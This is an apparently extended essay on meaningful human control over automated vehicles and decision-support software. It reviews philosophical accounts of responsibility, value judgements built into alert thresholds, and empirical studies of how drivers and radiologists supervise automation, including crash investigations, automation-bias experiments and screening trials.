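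In 2016 a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver had a duty to watch. Tesla argued that the car had behaved within its known limits and that he had not been monitoring it, despite several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) use the crash in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* to show how a system can have a human supervisor and still be outside meaningful human control.

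Reasons can be arranged on a scale according to how closely they bear on what a system does. A car's right turn may reflect the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, and her hope of being well rested for work the next day. The intention to turn is proximal, and the plans behind it are more distal. Laws and social norms are usually more distal still, and they belong to legislators or society rather than to the driver.

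The Tesla responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car served that plan badly. It failed to detect the lorry, and it could not check whether he was ready to take over and, if he wasn't, slow to a stop in the emergency lane. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, since he may not have understood the car's limits or his own, and the name "Autopilot" probably added to any misunderstanding.

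Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can give people more control. A car that detects an inattentive driver and stops safely does more by itself than the 2016 Tesla did, but it also responds to more of what the driver wants.

An unsupervised vehicle could meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might remain under control if it had a separate lane. Imagine a driverless shuttle in such a lane that obeys the traffic rules and stops where passengers ask or when something blocks the way. Its operations manager has studied its limits, decides when the weather is too bad to run it, and knows she will have to answer for an accident. Nobody watches the shuttle or can steer it, but passengers on an ordinary bus don't steer either, and they still get where they planned to go. The shuttle responds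 to the reasons of its passengers, its operator and the people who made the traffic rules, and its behaviour traces back to a manager who understands it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio even allow for long delays between a person's reason and the machine's response, as when someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. That seems right unless conditions change before the signal arrives, as they may in Matthias's sandstorm.

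To illustrate how a car should choose between conflicting reasons, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule. The car acts on a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain. They apply the rule to two neighbours, Lucy and John. Lucy dislikes automation and drives herself home in thick fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck she hasn't seen and swerves around it, because her wish to drive straight on conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck in automated mode and wants to keep going, but the car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help the victims, as the law requires.

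Lucy would probably be grateful, but John's case is stranger. His car may well be under meaningful human control, but not under John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this, since they think a company, a state or a society can have such control, and they say reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should favour. A prison door is also under human control, but that doesn't help the prisoner. People who ask for human control over machines often mean control by the people whom the machines affect or obey, and the two conditions don't guarantee this.

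### Whose decision it was

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to ensure that somebody can be responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. Altehenger and colleagues point out that some contributors to the debate about responsibility gaps ask who deserves punishment, while others ask who has to explain. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) follows the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker in distinguishing three "faces" of responsibility.

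| Face | What it asks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who is to blame, or to praise? | Knowing what one is doing and having control over it |
| Answerability | Who can justify the decision? | Being able to give the reasons for it |
| Attributability | Whose decision was it? | The decision expressing one's own value judgements |

One person often has all three, but a person can also have only one or two. A manager may take the blame for a decision her employee made. An official who relied on an opaque program may be unable to justify a refusal, and may deserve blame for that reason, since relying on the program was negligent.

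Zeiser thinks it is natural to focus on accountability when a driverless car hits someone, because nobody thinks each of the car's movements was a human action. With decision support, a person makes the final decision, at least formally, so we can ask whether the decision is hers in any deeper sense.

His main example is Susan, a recruiter with many applications for one job. If she read them all herself, she would judge them by what she values on her company's behalf. She wants a diverse staff with a balance of men and women, but sometimes puts team spirit or a specialist skill first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. A careful observer could learn a lot about Susan as a recruiter from the people she hires.

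To save time, she uses a program that ranks the applicants and recommends the best. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how much a commitment to diversity counts. If she follows its recommendation, those weights help determine who gets the job, even though she has never agreed to them. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and that the person deciding has not endorsed as her own.

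The gap can arise even if the program makes no factual mistakes. Suppose it correctly infers that one applicant works 70 hours a week and moves him up the list for that reason, when Susan would have moved him down. Even if she happened to share the program's preference, Zeiser would still see a problem, because a decision expresses her judgement only if she has some insight into the values behind it.

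A decision-support system can also create the responsibility gap that philosophers first expected from autonomous machines. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses a case from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, an HR executive, rejects an applicant because an accredited program recommends it. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to think that it isn't, and he can't see its reasoning. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses, because he couldn't have known about it, he can't justify it, and it doesn't express anything he believes.

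This leaves open whether someone else is to blame, such as the developer or the body that accredited the program. It also depends on Herbert having good grounds for trusting the program. If colleagues had warned him that it rarely recommended Black women, he would be at fault for ignoring the warning.

A system can also be under meaningful human control when its user doesn't own the decision. Susan's program might respond to employment law and her company's hiring policy, and its developer might understand it and accept responsibility for it. The program could then meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, although the choice of applicant would not be Susan's. Zeiser therefore thinks meaningful human control only partly addresses his problem.

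It may not be bad if the choice isn't Susan's, because she works for a company that may reasonably want its own values to determine it. The case for ownership seems stronger for a judge passing sentence, because society appoints judges partly for their judgement. Zeiser doesn't say which decisions call for this kind of responsibility. He accepts that a person could agree to be accountable without owning the decision where we mainly want someone to take the blame or pay compensation.

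### Three remedies

How to close the gap depends on whether the tool is prescriptive and recommends an action, as Susan's does, or descriptive and only supplies information, such as the probability that a mole is cancerous. Zeiser considers three remedies.

One way to give the user ownership of the decision is to let her endorse the tool's values, which requires her to know what they are. Explanations from the program can help. For instance, Susan might learn that an applicant would have made the shortlist with two more years of experience. Baum and colleagues note that explanations can reveal two kinds of disagreement, one about the facts and the other about what the facts count in favour of. The second matters more for ownership. But current methods mostly show which inputs affected the result. A heat map on a medical scan marks the area that influenced the program, but the doctor still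 has to work out whether the program should have relied on that area. Zeiser would prefer, where possible, programs simple enough to understand from the start.

Some recommendations are hard to endorse even with a good explanation. One breast cancer program predicts which treatment other physicians would choose, based on their past decisions, and doctors can read its probabilities as recommendations. Those physicians presumably had views on how much suffering a longer life was worth. The program blends their views, so a doctor can't tell which view she would be accepting.

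If Susan disagrees with the values she finds built into the program, she needs to be able to change it, not just understand it better. Another remedy is therefore to let users customise the tool. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall has argued that medical programs should adapt to each patient's values, and Zeiser wants something similar for decision-makers. He thinks tools should act on preferences that the user states or picks from a menu, because a tool that guesses her preferences from her data would make its values harder for her to identify.

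Customisation has a drawback that Zeiser doesn't discuss. A recruiter who can set any weights can set discriminatory ones. If every judge adjusted a risk program to match her own severity, each sentence would better reflect the judge's values, but two people who had committed the same crime might get very different sentences.

The last remedy is to keep values out of the tool and leave them to the user. If a program reports only that a mole may be cancerous, it seems to supply the facts and let the doctor and patient use their own values to decide whether to remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone.

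Zeiser thinks this is better than a recommendation but less neutral than it looks. Developers have to decide what to measure, which data to collect and which standard of fairness to apply. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made the most errors on women with darker skin, largely because of unrepresentative training data. The developers had probably been careless rather than malicious. But correcting the data also requires value judgements about which groups to compare and which past injustices to take into account.

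### The values in an alert

Philosophers of science, including Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas, have argued that deciding that there is enough evidence to accept a claim always involves values, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A simple alert illustrates this.

Suppose a hospital program estimates each patient's risk of a dangerous infection and alerts the clinician if the risk is high enough. It recommends no treatment, so it looks descriptive. But someone had to decide what "high enough" means. Let *p* be the patient's risk, *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of missing an infection, and assume that correct outputs cost nothing. An alert then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. The program should alert when silence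 would cost more, which is when

*p* > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>).

The threshold depends entirely on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Patient at 12% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 19 false alarms | 1/20, or 5% | Alert |
| 4 false alarms | 1/5, or 20% | No alert |

For example, suppose 100 patients each have a 12% risk of infection. Alerting for all of them would cause about 88 false alarms, and staying silent would miss about 12 infections. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the 12 misses are as bad as 228 false alarms, so alerting is better. If a miss is only as bad as 4 false alarms, the 12 misses are as bad as 48, so silence is better.

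The two versions of the program give every patient the same risk estimate, so testing the estimates can't show which threshold is right. Choosing a threshold means judging how much unnecessary treatment and lost time is worth accepting to catch one more infection. The clinician sees only whether there was an alert, and with the 20% threshold, no alert could mean a risk of 1% or 19%. A cautious doctor who would have ordered a blood test at a 12% risk doesn't order it, and the decision reflects the caution of whoever set the threshold instead of hers.

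Showing the number would return this judgement to the doctor. But if she has 40 patients, she may want alerts because she can't keep checking 40 percentages. The right threshold may also depend on the ward, since nurses who hear false alarms all day may stop responding to real ones. The hospital could therefore reasonably set one threshold for everybody. The doctor would then own less of the decision, but she could at least know what the hospital had chosen and why.

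All of this holds whether the machine only advises or acts on its own. The engineers of an automatic emergency brake, which acts without human approval, set a threshold in much the same way.

### Advisers and textbooks also have values

People relied on other people's value judgements long before decision-support software existed. A medical textbook that calls a blood result "abnormal" uses a cut-off that somebody chose, and a consultant who says "I wouldn't worry" has weighed the risks for her colleague. If such advice doesn't stop a decision from being the doctor's own, it isn't obvious why a program's advice should.

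Zeiser agrees that we can't avoid relying on others in this way. But he replies that machine learning involves value judgements at many stages, and that developers often make them by intuition rather than by a method others could examine. He cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who compared choosing the inputs for a model to a "dark art".

This reply identifies a real problem, but it seems that better documentation could reduce it. Textbook authors don't always explain their cut-offs either. The contrast with a human colleague is more convincing, because the doctor can ask how worried the colleague would be at a slightly higher reading, or whether he is generally cautious. Zeiser himself suggests that attributability may come in degrees, depending on how well people understand the tools they use. If so, a well-documented program might leave a doctor with more ownership of her decision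 than an old textbook would.

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina considers a similar objection, that habits and social conventions also shape our decisions. She replies that AI takes over parts of our thinking in ways nothing did before, and that we may lose abilities as a result. But she doesn't think this excuses the user, who is still free and can still look for relevant information.

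Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal he can't see, with only a program's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The program, like the one described earlier, recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Babushkina thinks ethicists ask too often whom to blame after such a decision goes wrong, and too rarely what the person should do before making it. He should consider what reason he has to believe the program. This helps with Zeiser's problem, because someone who can't make a tool's values her own may still be responsible for choosing to rely on it. But this would be hard for the user in the example, who knows only that the program has a high success rate and has no obvious way to find out about the snow.

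### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but it leaves open whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit this, and say that people who accept the condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds that the word "reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

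Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is supposed to explain why a drug addict may lack control over what he does. An addict acts on motivating reasons every time he takes the drug, so he must be failing to respond to his normative reasons, such as that he would have a better life if he stopped. If meaningful human control is appealing because it draws on this theory, a system should track normative reasons as well.

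Veluwenkamp then argues that tracking can't tell us who is responsible if certain moral theories are true.

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Its supporters say that the tracking condition helps to do this, by identifying the people whose reasons the system follows.
3. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all reasons are agent-neutral, which means that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone.
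4. If so, no set of reasons belongs to the driver rather than the designer, and tracking cannot pick out either of them.

A defender could reject such moral theories, but many people find them plausible. Or she could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but she would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine how the system ought to behave.

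The example of a commander who orders an unlawful attack supports his choice. If tracking means responding to normative reasons, her weapon fails the condition, because the facts count against the attack. She is still obviously responsible, and tracing explains why.

Kozlovski objects that a machine that tracked only normative reasons could become a meddler. A car should probably refuse if its passenger wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But suppose a gambling addict wants to go to a casino and lose his savings for his child's education. He has excellent reasons not to go, but it still seems wrong for his car to refuse to take him. One proposal is to fix moral limits in advance, so that the car never leaves the road except in an emergency and never judges its passenger's choice of destination.

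Kozlovski's own worry is that even the right reasons may not settle what to do. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should decide the matter, and for many people it wouldn't.

Susan could easily face such a choice, between an applicant with rare skills and one who would work better with the team. A program that has to produce a ranking will put one of them first. Kozlovski discusses Ruth Chang's view that a person can then commit to one option, and that such commitments help make her who she is. If Chang is right, the program takes over the choices in which Susan's own values would have made the most difference. It might be better if the program reported that the two applicants can't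 be ranked. Kozlovski leaves solutions to later work.

### What a regulator could enforce

An inspector can check whether a driver had her hands on the wheel or whether an officer approved a loan. It is much harder to check whether a car responds to the relevant human reasons, or whether a recruiter has endorsed the weights in her software. Vague conditions may also suit companies, since almost any system responds to somebody's reasons, even if they are only the seller's. Legislators do sometimes use conditions like these, as in Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement".

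Asking people whether they feel responsible isn't enough either. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there is no real gap in blame. Indirect control is enough for blame, and some harms are nobody's fault with or without a machine, as when a pedestrian runs in front of a careful driver. The more urgent problem, on this view, is that people who rely on AI may stop experiencing its results as their own, and so stop feeling that they have to explain them or prevent harm. Khomkhunsorn hopes the tracing condition can restore this sense of responsibility. That would help people who feel too little responsibility, but not Susan if she already feels that every choice is hers because she has never noticed the program's weights.

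Regulators could turn parts of the theory into duties. They could require a company to name the person to whom a system's behaviour traces back, and then test whether she understands its limits. They could require hospitals to publish their alert thresholds and the judgement behind them, and employers to show recruiters the weights in a ranking program. These measures would give only indirect evidence of control, since someone can sign a list of weights without thinking about it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree, so a regulator would still have to choose a minimum. Researchers, including Suryana (2026) in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, are still working on how to apply the conditions in practice.

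A theory of control is therefore more likely to guide rules about duties than to replace them. For example, the tracing condition is one way to judge whether it is fair to make drivers watch the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers need psychological evidence about whether drivers are able and motivated to supervise a car before anyone expects them to.

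## Does the supervising human really take part?

Whether people can supervise machines is largely a question of fact, and each of the four positions depends on the answer. A driver may have to watch the road while the car steers, and a radiologist may have to confirm a program's reading of a scan. If they can notice the machine's mistakes and correct them in time, the line between assistance and autonomy marks a real difference in who shapes the outcome. If they can't, an assistance system is close to an autonomous one. Defenders of a difference of kind would then lose their contrast, because no person would really make the decision in either kind of system. Legislators would be giving people a duty they cannot carry out, and a person's presence would be poor evidence of control.

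A good test of whether the supervising human takes part is whether they would have changed the outcome if the machine had been wrong. Sitting in the driver's seat or signing the form isn't enough. An attentive driver and a sleeping one get the same result as long as the car makes no mistakes, so the most useful evidence comes from cases in which the machine fails.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about industrial plants, where designers tended to see operators as unreliable and tried to automate their work. The designers left operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which meant watching the automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong.

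Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators who aren't controlling the process also lose track of it. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly hasn't had that preparation and must act on very little information.

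Operators' skills also decline with disuse. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After months of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the beginner, and she will have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations of operators would lack. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most investment in operator training.

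Bainbridge's most radical point is that even an attentive operator has "an impossible task". Engineers install a computer because it decides better than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator can't check each decision as it happens, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear how the operator could tell which results to accept.

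Bainbridge's argument is too strong as a general claim. A supervisor may have information that the machine lacks, as when a driver sees a police officer waving traffic away from an accident. Some answers are also easier to check than to find. It may take hours to draw up a hospital rota, but only a moment to see that it puts the same nurse on two wards at once. The argument is strongest when the person has no more information than the machine and is worse at using it.

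Later psychologists described another mechanism, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A driver may fail to brake because the car gave no warning, or a doctor may prescribe the wrong drug because a program recommended it. It can affect people who are alert and working hard, so it doesn't depend on boredom.

### Watching a car that drives well

Bainbridge's operators were professionals in a control room. Ordinary drivers do a similar job when they use Level 2 systems, and most have no training for it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to observe such drivers over several weeks.

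*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial in which 29 people used Volvo's Pilot Assist. The researchers recorded when drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something distracting, such as checking a phone. In the last two weeks, the odds of such behaviour were higher with Pilot Assist than in unassisted driving. Drivers choose when to switch the system on and may choose easy stretches of road, so the automation may not explain the whole difference. Two of the three groups became less attentive over time, and the other was inattentive from the start. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports that drivers were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time while using the system.

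A second study followed 14 people for a month as they drove a Tesla, having never used partial automation before. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they drove more than 19,300 kilometres with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every five kilometres. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the car at that time monitored attention only with a sensor that detected force on the wheel. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that if you teach people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. The drivers' quick responses are therefore weak evidence that they were watching the road.

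Cameras that follow the driver's eyes measure attention more directly, but they can also fail. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examines two crashes from 2024. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads but requires them to keep watching.

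In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 120 kilometres an hour at night hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. During the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the console screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. The monitoring software still classified him as attentive, because each glance at the road, however brief, restarted the countdown to the next alert. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He had an obvious reason to say so, but he may also have believed it.

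Moments earlier, the driver of the car ahead had noticed the Honda just in time to change lanes. The investigators thought the Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled the situation. An attentive person might therefore have prevented a crash that the machine could not, which is a good reason to want a supervisor but also to worry about relying on an inattentive one.

In the other crash, in Philadelphia, a driver hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. She was impaired by substance use, speeding, and probably using her phone. Investigators later put another person in the same model with a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the software recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The two crashes show that a driver can be inattentive even when the car's attention monitor is working, but they can't show how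 often this happens.

Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argues that better eye tracking would not fully solve the problem, because a person can look at the road without taking in what she sees. He describes a BMW system that changes lanes by itself and treats the driver's glance at the side mirror as confirmation. A driver may glance at the mirror without intending to approve anything, even though this looks like approval before action on the ten-step scale.

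### How far the car goes before someone takes over

At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second. If the driver takes five seconds to regain control, the car travels about 153 metres in that time. If she then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car travels about another 67 metres before it stops.

In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large review earlier research and collect measurements of how long people take. The table converts these times into distances travelled at 110 kilometres an hour.

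| Measurement | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest response in an emergency | 1.2 seconds | 37 metres |
| Warning needed for a safe takeover, in one study | 7 seconds | 214 metres |
| Slowest response in an emergency | 15 seconds | 458 metres |
| Slowest takeover without time pressure | 25.7 seconds | 785 metres |
| Time to steady the steering afterwards | 35 to 40 seconds | 1.1 to 1.2 kilometres |

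The range of takeover times matters more than the average, because a warning just long enough for the median driver is too short for half of all drivers. Banks and her colleagues also cite research suggesting that most errors occur in the first seconds after a takeover, so a driver who has just taken over is not yet as safe as one who was driving all along.

A driver who has to respond to an alarm has an easier job than one who has to notice a failure herself. A Level 3 car should normally alert the driver when she needs to take over, but a Level 2 car may not. The San Antonio driver received no alert in the last five seconds, during which his car travelled about 167 metres. Long takeover times are therefore a strong objection to treating the Level 2 driver as a reliable backup, but a weaker objection to a Level 3 car that warns the driver well in advance and can stop safely if she doesn't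 respond.

### Crash rates with and without automation

Distraction would matter less if the machine compensated for it. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for this effect in police-reported crashes from 17 American states. She compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking or a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane. If partial automation prevents crashes, the benefit should appear on motorways, where people use it most, rather than on slow local roads.

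| Type of crash | Difference on motorways | Difference on roads limited to 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car ahead | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% lower, not statistically significant | No significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes, and even fewer on roads where drivers seldom used it. Partial automation can hardly explain the second result, but better headlights or more careful buyers might. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but her study does not show that it causes them either. She didn't know whether the system was on when a car crashed, the numbers were small, and the systems were early designs.

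Automatic emergency braking did much better. Among the Nissans, the combination of emergency braking and collision warnings was associated with about half as many crashes into the car ahead. With this feature, the human drives and the machine monitors her, intervening when she fails to react. Level 2 automation reverses these roles, so the human has to monitor the machine, which Bainbridge thought was the job people did worst.

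Cars with nobody at the wheel now have a substantial record too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo taxis with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the human drivers' 4.06. Because companies have to report far smaller bumps than drivers do, the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

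The comparison covers one company's cars, over about 50 million miles, and excludes motorways. The human figure also includes drunk and distracted drivers. More importantly, the comparison is not between the taxis and supervised cars. It shows that a car designed to work without a driver, as Waymo's are, can have a low crash rate with nobody on board watching the road, but not that a Level 2 car would be safer without its driver.

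### Doctors given wrong advice

An experiment published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues suggested that expertise offers only partial protection, even in medicine, where supervision looks more promising because radiologists have years of training and usually more than five seconds. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI program. In the main set of 40 mammograms, they had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

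| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70 per cent of the time. When the figures in the table are weighted by the numbers of right and wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists were right about 62 per cent of the time, which is worse than copying, and the most experienced about 71 per cent, which is hardly better. The conditions were artificial, since a program that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably lose its users' trust. Also, only five of the radiologists were very experienced. But the large drop in accuracy in every group is hard to explain if the radiologists were judging the images independently.

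A 2025 trial in Pakistan, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, found a smaller effect with a chatbot. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases using a language model's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. Doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored about 85 per cent, while those who saw deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent. The training evidently hadn't fully protected them from being misled, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

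A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues also provides some evidence of the skill loss that Bainbridge described. It compared colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may account for some of the fall. If the doctors did become less skilled, patients would be worse off mainly when the AI was unavailable or missed something.

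The strongest evidence for AI-supported reading comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or an AI-supported process. In the AI-supported process, a program scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores. Results published in 2025 showed that this process found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual process, and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. Results from 2026 showed that it was no worse on cancers that appeared between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under the usual process.

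These results matter much more to patients than those of an experiment with planted errors. But they measure how well radiologists and the program perform together, not how often a radiologist would catch the program's mistakes. Radiologists who always followed an excellent program would also get excellent results. So the trial is a good reason to use the program, but weaker evidence that the radiologist's own judgement shaped each decision.

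### When oversight excuses a flawed system

If human supervision often fails, rules that require it may do too little good and also cause harm. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies.

1. Governments allow officials to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies call for.
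3. The requirement therefore doesn't remove the risks, but it makes the algorithms look safe enough to use.
4. When one of them causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Suppose a welfare office buys a program that wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. The office might have to show that the program is accurate before using it, unless it can say that a caseworker makes every final decision. It can say this even if she has two minutes for each file and her manager questions every disagreement with the program. The same problem can arise when a person approves a software agent's hundredth request of the day, or a proposed military target after a few seconds' review.

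Green's argument depends mostly on his second premise. The evidence from driving and radiology supports it for many arrangements, but people do sometimes correct machines, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. A reviewer can also help a claimant in ways that have little to do with accuracy, such as listening to her explanation or telling her how to appeal. A ban on relying on human oversight would lose these benefits.

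Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review, but he does not propose such a ban. These requirements seem right because they put the burden on the people who can run the tests. A similar demand would be reasonable for a carmaker that relies on customers to notice what its software misses.

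### What makes supervision better

Stricter attention monitoring would probably have helped in San Antonio. The Ford driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but his car would alert him only after he had looked away for five seconds without a break. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, expects a warning after three seconds. It also expects the car to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and to restart the count only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. The Ford driver's last three glances at the road were all much shorter than that. The NTSB now wants American regulators to require warnings about repeated short glances.

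Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Some systems allow shared steering, which means they stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, while others stop centring the car in its lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of owners of both kinds. Teslarati reports that owners with shared steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than the other owners to say they would stay hands-free when the traffic or the road became stressful. The survey covers only what drivers say they would do. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but neither driver in the two fatal crashes used it.

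Practice can slow the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that was impractical, train on a simulator. She added that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than particular responses. Hospitals could similarly have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, though they would have to consider whether those patients might get worse care.

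People can also judge a case before they see the machine's advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations compared with showing an explanation next to the advice. But participants liked them less, and deciding first takes time. Bainbridge cites an earlier study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer.

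German breast screening has used an arrangement that avoids much of this extra work. In a study of about 460,000 women that Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, a program alerted radiologists when it found something highly suspicious in a mammogram they had judged normal. This happened about 4,000 times and led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the program, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But the order of events matters, because radiologists have already formed a view when an alert appears. They then have to reconsider only a small number of images.

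### When a supervisor improves the result

A supervisor can correct a machine's errors, but she can also overrule it when it is right. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. If all errors are equally serious, she improves the overall result only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

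Suppose she corrects half of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct outputs. If the machine gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, she corrects 50 and spoils 9. If a better machine gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 5 and spoils about 10, so she now makes the results slightly worse instead of better, although she works just as well as before. Bainbridge's account suggests that she would also catch a smaller share of errors as they became rarer.

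Hitting a stationary car is usually much more harmful than braking unnecessarily, so an attentive driver can be worth having even if she rarely has to intervene. She helps most when she can see a distant hazard that the car cannot detect, and when the car keeps her eyes on the road and her hands involved in the driving. If the car fails quickly and without warning, or if she has been looking at her phone for a long time, she helps very little, and the car is in effect driving alone.

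A doctor who reviews a program's diagnosis adds most when she has the experience to disagree, information the program lacks, and time to form her own view before seeing its answer. A junior doctor who sees the answer first may add almost nothing to the diagnosis, though she can still explain it to the patient and notice if the patient doesn't want the treatment. The same program may therefore only assist doctors at one hospital but in effect make the diagnosis at another.

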